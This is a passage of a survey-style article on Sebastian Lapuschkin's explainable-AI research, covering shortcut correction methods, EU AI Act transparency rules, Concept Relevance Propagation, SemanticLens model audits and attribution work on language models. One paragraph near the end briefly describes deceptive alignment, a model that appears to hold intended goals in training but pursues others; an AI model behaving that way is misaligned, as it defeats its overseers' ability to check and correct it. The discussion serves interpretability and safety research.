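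Lapuschkin co-authored the Graz study *Explainable Concept Mappings of MRI* with Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues, but not their earlier study on using explanations to guide training. He also did not co-author *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), in which Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues in Berlin found that PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, matched lung X-rays by the text annotations on them.

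### A comparison with other correction methods

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods under deliberately difficult conditions. Most of their data sets had 1,000 pictures, and the groups that did not follow the spurious correlation had as few as eight pictures for training and two for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The pictures ranged from artificial squares to breast cancer tissue and ovarian follicles.

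They scored each method by average group accuracy, which weights rare and common groups equally. The table shows the mean over all nine data sets, calculated from their results, and the score for follicles, the only data set whose imbalance they did not change.

| Method | How it corrects the model | Mean | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | 68.8% | 82.7% |
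| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the artefact direction, then fine-tunes | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the artefact direction | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered pictures that an expert has labelled | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The three explanation-based methods, at the bottom of the table, did best on average. On follicles, though, Deep Feature Reweighting, a far simpler method, beat both versions of ClArC. The follicle test set had only about 150 pictures, so small differences mean little. On one version of the cancer data, RR-ClArC and CFKD brought no improvement.

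The study is less independent than its title suggests. CFKD is Bender's own method, and both authors belong to the machine learning group at TU Berlin, as did two of the original ClArC paper's authors. The design also helped CFKD. The method alters each picture until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class. In the study, a second model trained on balanced data filled the expert's role, but a hospital with only biased data would not have such a model. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for a data set of 1,000. Deep Feature Reweighting had to reuse training pictures, although its inventors advise against this.

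The results for ClArC are more informative because Delzer and Bender had no stake in it. Every method except CFKD needs group labels, which record whether each picture has the artefact, and the table gives scores on the assumption that these labels are correct. The researchers tried to get the labels from SpRAy but failed on four of the nine data sets. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which artefact they were looking for. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on follicles, which was worse than no correction.

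Some of this comes from having extremely little data. With two validation pictures per rare group, choosing the best version of a model is close to guesswork. SpRAy also sometimes found a different pattern from the intended one, such as a black bar across some tissue pictures, which could have been a real shortcut. Even so, small and unbalanced datasets are common in medicine. Lapuschkin and his co-authors make a good case that a known artefact can often be removed. Getting usable labels for an unknown artefact is much less reliable and takes more expert time than "semi-automated" suggests.

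### What European law asks for

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped this kind of analysis would help confirm the trustworthiness, fairness and accountability of AI systems under rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2025 Fraunhofer HHI linked explainable AI to the EU's AI Act. The EU also helped fund the 2025 medical study through two projects, iToBoS, which develops a body scanner for the early detection of melanoma, and TEMA, which is about managing natural disasters.

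The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Three of its articles bear directly on the group's argument:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires that the people who use a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".
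- Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the person in charge can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions.

None of these articles requires a heatmap, a search for shortcuts or any other particular explanation method. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but not of the network's internal workings. A provider could therefore try to comply using only good documentation and test results. If the test data shared an artefact with the training data, the stated accuracy would be misleading, as the 2019 paper describes. Article 10 offers some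 protection by requiring providers to examine their data for possible biases and to use sufficiently representative data. SpRAy or Reveal to Revise could help with that, but so could tests on data from other hospitals.

Under the Act as adopted, the rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

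Lapuschkin does not appear to have taken a public position on whether the law should require explanation methods, which ones a certifier should accept, or whether the high-risk rules should be delayed. He expressed the hope in the 2019 paper jointly with five co-authors, and his institute made the link to the AI Act.

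## From heatmaps to the inside of the model (2022–2026)

Lapuschkin has criticised XAI for leaving too much interpretation to people, for example in his lecture abstract for Universität Bremen. He was blunter in his abstract for a guest lecture in Leipzig, *XAI as a Tool Beyond Model Understanding* (2024). He wrote that most approaches provide "very limited insights" and largely leave the burden of "(mis)interpreting their outputs" to the user. He planned to focus on how much human labour XAI requires and how much of that labour software could take over.

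His colleague Samek (2023) illustrates the problem in *Concept-Level Explainable AI* with a heatmap that could mean the model was responding to laughing, to the colour of the teeth, or to their size.

### How Concept Relevance Propagation works

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends LRP to the patterns a network detects on the way to its answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, with Lapuschkin as last author, introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). A concept is a pattern, such as "fur", that a person can name and that part of a network responds to. In image networks, that part is usually a channel, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the picture.

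CRP starts with an ordinary LRP pass, which gives every neuron a relevance score on the way down to the pixels. The scores rank the channels in a layer by how much they contributed to this one prediction. CRP then repeats the backward pass for a chosen channel and blocks the relevance of all the others in that layer:

```
R_i←j = ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) · δ_j · R_j
```

Here δ_j is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the rest, and otherwise this is the basic LRP rule. In the earlier two-neuron example, the first neuron passed relevances of 3 and 2 to the inputs and the second passed −1 and 4. LRP shows only the sums, 2 and 6. CRP gives a separate heatmap for each neuron, showing that input 1 supported the output through the first neuron and counted against it through the second.

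A person still needs to know what the channel stands for. Researchers had usually looked for the pictures that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the pictures in which it received the most relevance and crop them to the relevant region, a method they call Relevance Maximization. The two selections can differ, because a channel may be active without affecting the answer. In one network, several channels responded to the buttons on a remote control. Those for round buttons counted towards "remote control", one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and another was active but received no relevance.

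### What a heatmap leaves open

For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the network had used the colour or the shape of these features, or how much the feathers mattered.

CRP found channels that the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, two "dots" channels on the body, and one for longer dots and stripes on the wings. The reference pictures for the "red spot" channel were all red, which suggests that colour mattered. When the researchers added up each channel's relevance, the dotted texture came out as the most important feature, although the heatmap had drawn attention to the head. The researchers acknowledge that the names are their subjective reading of the reference pictures.

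They also used CRP on a picture of a safe with a watermark across it. The network had channels for the watermark, but when the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant ones, it still recognised the safe. They then searched for other pictures in which one of these channels mattered, and found similar watermarks on whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would also remove valid evidence.

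In a user study, people had to judge from explanations whether a black border around a picture had influenced a model. Guessing would give 50% in both columns:

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw Integrated Gradients did worst and reported the highest confidence. Those who saw CRP did best but rated its explanations the least clear. The study supports using CRP to check for a shortcut that people already suspect. It doesn't test whether people can discover an unknown one, because the participants knew about the border.

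In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022), Lapuschkin and colleagues applied CRP to models that locate objects in pictures. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP)*, they found concepts that focus on the background instead of the object. His Leipzig abstract also mentions Prototypical Concept-based Explanation (PCX), which groups a model's predictions for a class by the concepts the model used. A person can then study a few typical cases and check any prediction that fits none of them.

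### From single predictions to every neuron

Looking at reference pictures takes time, and a standard ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer alone. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Lapuschkin and Samek led the team, which released a preprint in January 2025 and published the journal version in August.

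SemanticLens relies on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can reuse. CLIP, for example, learned from pictures and their captions to turn both into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" end up close together. The method has three steps:

1. For each neuron k, collect the pictures that activate it most, and use CRP to crop them to the relevant part.
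2. Put these n pictures through the foundation model F and average the results. About 30 pictures per neuron were enough on ImageNet.
3. Use CRP to measure how much each neuron contributes to particular predictions.

The second step gives each neuron a vector:

```
θ_k = (1/n) Σ_x F(x)
```

To search for "watermark", the researchers compute the word's vector and find the neurons whose vectors point in the most similar direction. From each neuron's similarity to a word, they subtract its similarity to an empty text as a baseline. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text. Its score is 0.08, so it can take the label. If its similarity to every available label were below 0.22, it would stay unlabelled. The researchers can also use the same vectors to compare two models, even if their architectures differ.

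The first step of SemanticLens partly departs from the CRP paper, which had argued that the pictures that activate a neuron most can misrepresent how the model uses it. The third step uses relevance again, but the label still depends on activation.

To audit a model with SemanticLens, people list valid and spurious concepts, and the tool shows which neurons match either list and how much they matter. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet used neurons for curved horns and rough fur to recognize "ox", but also neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues tested this with generated pictures that contained these spurious features but no ox. With one spurious feature, the model's "ox" scores stayed clearly below those for real oxen (AUROC above 0.98). With all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for over half of the pictures. They also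 checked 26 other classes and found relevant spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel".

### The melanoma audit

Dermatologists use the ABCDE rule to spot melanoma by eye: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (change over time). Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to check whether a VGG16 network trained on ISIC 2019 had learned matching concepts. They translated the rule into descriptions such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". For "evolving" they used "crusty surface", only a rough substitute, since a single picture can't show change.

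The network had neurons for several valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddish skin. Reddish skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it.

The researchers tried to repair the network either by removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer or by retraining it on pictures with artefacts added at random. Both methods improved accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. The pruned network remained highly sensitive to artefacts, and adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%, but retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity.

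This weakens the comparison with aircraft that the group uses to explain its aim. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) points to the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts, and engineers must understand and document what each one does and how reliable it is. Engineers design a part for a purpose and can test it against a specification, whereas a neuron has no specification and SemanticLens infers its role from example pictures after training. In the melanoma network, removing the neurons labelled as faulty left most of the fault in place, probably because other neurons carried the same information.

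### Wrong labels and missing ones

A label can also be wrong because the foundation model is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues reply that these models keep improving, and in their user studies, newer versions of CLIP came closer to people's judgments of which concepts are similar. That helps with everyday objects, but in medicine the foundation model may have the same fault that the audit is meant to find. The medical model PubMedCLIP, for example, matched lung X-rays by their text annotations. A model like that could give the name of a disease to a neuron that detects annotations.

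Some neurons match no label. In the ResNet50, the palm-tree, Indian-person and watermark neurons were first found in this group. The researchers identified them by looking at their pictures, then added the concepts to the spurious list. People also have to write the lists of valid and spurious concepts. In his slides *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, Samek recommends manual inspection of unmatched neurons, or "dark matter", although he also presents SemanticLens with the words "No need for human in the loop anymore". Lapuschkin's phrase "human labor vs automation" describes the situation better.

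*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a list of concepts leaves out. The method divides the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the outcome, and reports the share that none of them explains. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the layer encodes a concept in a way a linear method can't capture. Samek, Dreyer and Frederik Pahde are among the co-authors, but Lapuschkin is not.

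They also found that common auditing tools raise false alarms. One of these tools, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the layer, but the model may not use it. The researchers audited a skin-cancer network trained on images without a microscope rim, using test sets in which the rim was increasingly common on melanomas. ICON gave the rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The probe gave it up to 12%, and concept vectors, the kind of direction that ClArC uses to remove artefacts, also gave it high scores. When the researchers trained networks to use the rim, ICON gave it as much as 43%.

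They did not test SemanticLens, which should be less prone to this error because it measures a neuron's contribution to the output separately from the neuron's meaning.

### Language models

In 2023, when the CRP paper appeared in a journal, BIFOLD's *AI - finally explainable to humans* quoted Lapuschkin calling the method "the next step in AI explainability". He said the team was "very excited to apply our new method to large language models".

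Transformers, the networks behind these models, posed a problem for LRP. Its basic rule distributes relevance among activations multiplied by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. LRP therefore needed a way to redistribute relevance through this step (Fraunhofer HHI slides, 2024). AttnLRP, a 2024 method that Lapuschkin co-authored, assigns half the relevance to each factor.

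In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, with Lapuschkin again as last author, used AttnLRP to study how language models answer questions with the help of a supplied document. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between words. For example, if a document states that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, a model asked about his job can copy "firefighter" from the document or recall "boxer" from its training.

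The researchers gave three open models questions with documents that contained altered facts, and other questions with no document. For each head, they subtracted its average relevance without a document from its average relevance with one. They called the 100 heads with the highest differences in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads. In Llama 3.1, switching off 20 in-context or parametric heads, whichever suited the test, reduced recall (the share of the expected answer that appeared in the response) by 14% to 64% across tests. Switching off random heads made little difference. The heads they found with one set of questions also mattered for another.

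They then tried to make the heads do their supposed jobs in new settings. These are the recall scores for Llama 3.1:

| Intervention | Random heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer a question from one prompt to another that has none | 18.0% | 94.8% |
| Transfer facts about one person into a question about someone else | 6.7% | 38.8% |
| Make the model copy a poem title hidden in a text | 15.9% | 93.5% |

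The evidence is strong for heads that read the question or copy from the text, but weaker for stored facts. The researchers say they do not know how attention heads work with the network's other main components, which may also store knowledge. In-context heads also mattered when there was no document, probably because they help process the question.

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compute relevance for individual weights. To find the circuit for a task, they average each weight's relevance over example texts, then delete the least relevant weights for as long as performance stays above a threshold. The remaining weights are the circuit. One test task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They also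 correct a model without retraining it, by comparing relevance on toxic and ordinary texts and deleting the weights that matter mainly for the toxic ones.

A circuit of this kind shows which weights are enough for a task. It does not explain what they compute.

### How this compares with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, overlaps heavily with this later work. Dreyer and colleagues put "mechanistic" in their title, and Hatefi and colleagues call understanding internal mechanisms a central goal of both fields. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat input attribution as a separate family of methods, but they include much earlier research on network internals in the history of mechanistic interpretability. By that standard, the field includes the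 studies of attention heads and circuits but not LRP heatmaps.

Lapuschkin does not mention mechanistic interpretability in his two talk abstracts or the BIFOLD quotation, but he does draw some contrasts with it in work with co-authors. Hatefi and colleagues object that ACDC, a method that finds circuits by removing connections, needs a lot of computing, while LRP scores all components in one forward and one backward pass. They also argue that earlier circuits often apply only to particular inputs, while theirs consist of weights and stay the same across inputs. Which weights they keep still depends on the choice of example texts.

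Lapuschkin's group mostly asks whether a model relies on valid evidence or on a shortcut in a particular application. Barez and colleagues focus on AI safety, including deceptive alignment, where a model appears to have the intended goals in training but has others. Both groups think behavioural tests can miss the fault. An expert can often say in advance that a ruler should not affect a diagnosis, but it is much harder to list the concepts that would reveal deception.

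The models studied also differ, though less than they used to. Work on image networks shaped much of early mechanistic interpretability, before the field moved to language models. The Berlin group began studying language models later, and its audits with SemanticLens still cover image classifiers. Dreyer and colleagues leave generative models to future work.

The biggest technical disagreement is over which unit to study. SemanticLens describes single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so the average of a neuron's example pictures can match none of them well. Dreyer and colleagues measure how much a neuron mixes concepts by splitting its pictures into two clusters and comparing the clusters' meanings. They also found that training a network to keep fewer neurons active made the neurons clearer.

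Many mechanistic researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few simpler features from a large dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), who stress-tested the approach, say that if it succeeds, it is one of the most promising routes to human oversight. Dreyer and colleagues say SemanticLens could label these features in addition to neurons.

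That would carry over the features' weaknesses. Barez and colleagues list several, including duplicate features and features that differ between training runs with different random starts. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current interventions on these features are too unreliable for debugging. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data but failed to generalize to ordinary web text. They warn that the same could happen with a spurious correlation. If gender and profession are correlated in the autoencoder's training data, a feature may seem to link them, and correcting it may fail on data where they are not correlated. They also cite a success, in which features for a particular kind of programming code improved a model's performance on that code.

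Lee and colleagues start from much the same premise as Lapuschkin's group, that two models can behave identically for very different internal reasons. They would accept an explanation as part of a model's evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat an earlier criticism that heatmaps and pictures of what neurons respond to often give researchers intuition but no testable claim. Mechanistic researchers usually address this criticism by intervening on the model, but Lee and colleagues find that many of their claims still don't meet these criteria.

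The Berlin group's work meets this standard unevenly. Kahardipraja and colleagues predicted what particular heads would do in new prompts, then tested those predictions. The "ox" audit led to a prediction about pictures without an ox, which held mainly when several spurious features appeared together. In the melanoma audit, the names of the neurons suggested that removing 40 of them would end the network's dependence on artefacts, but the test showed that it did not.
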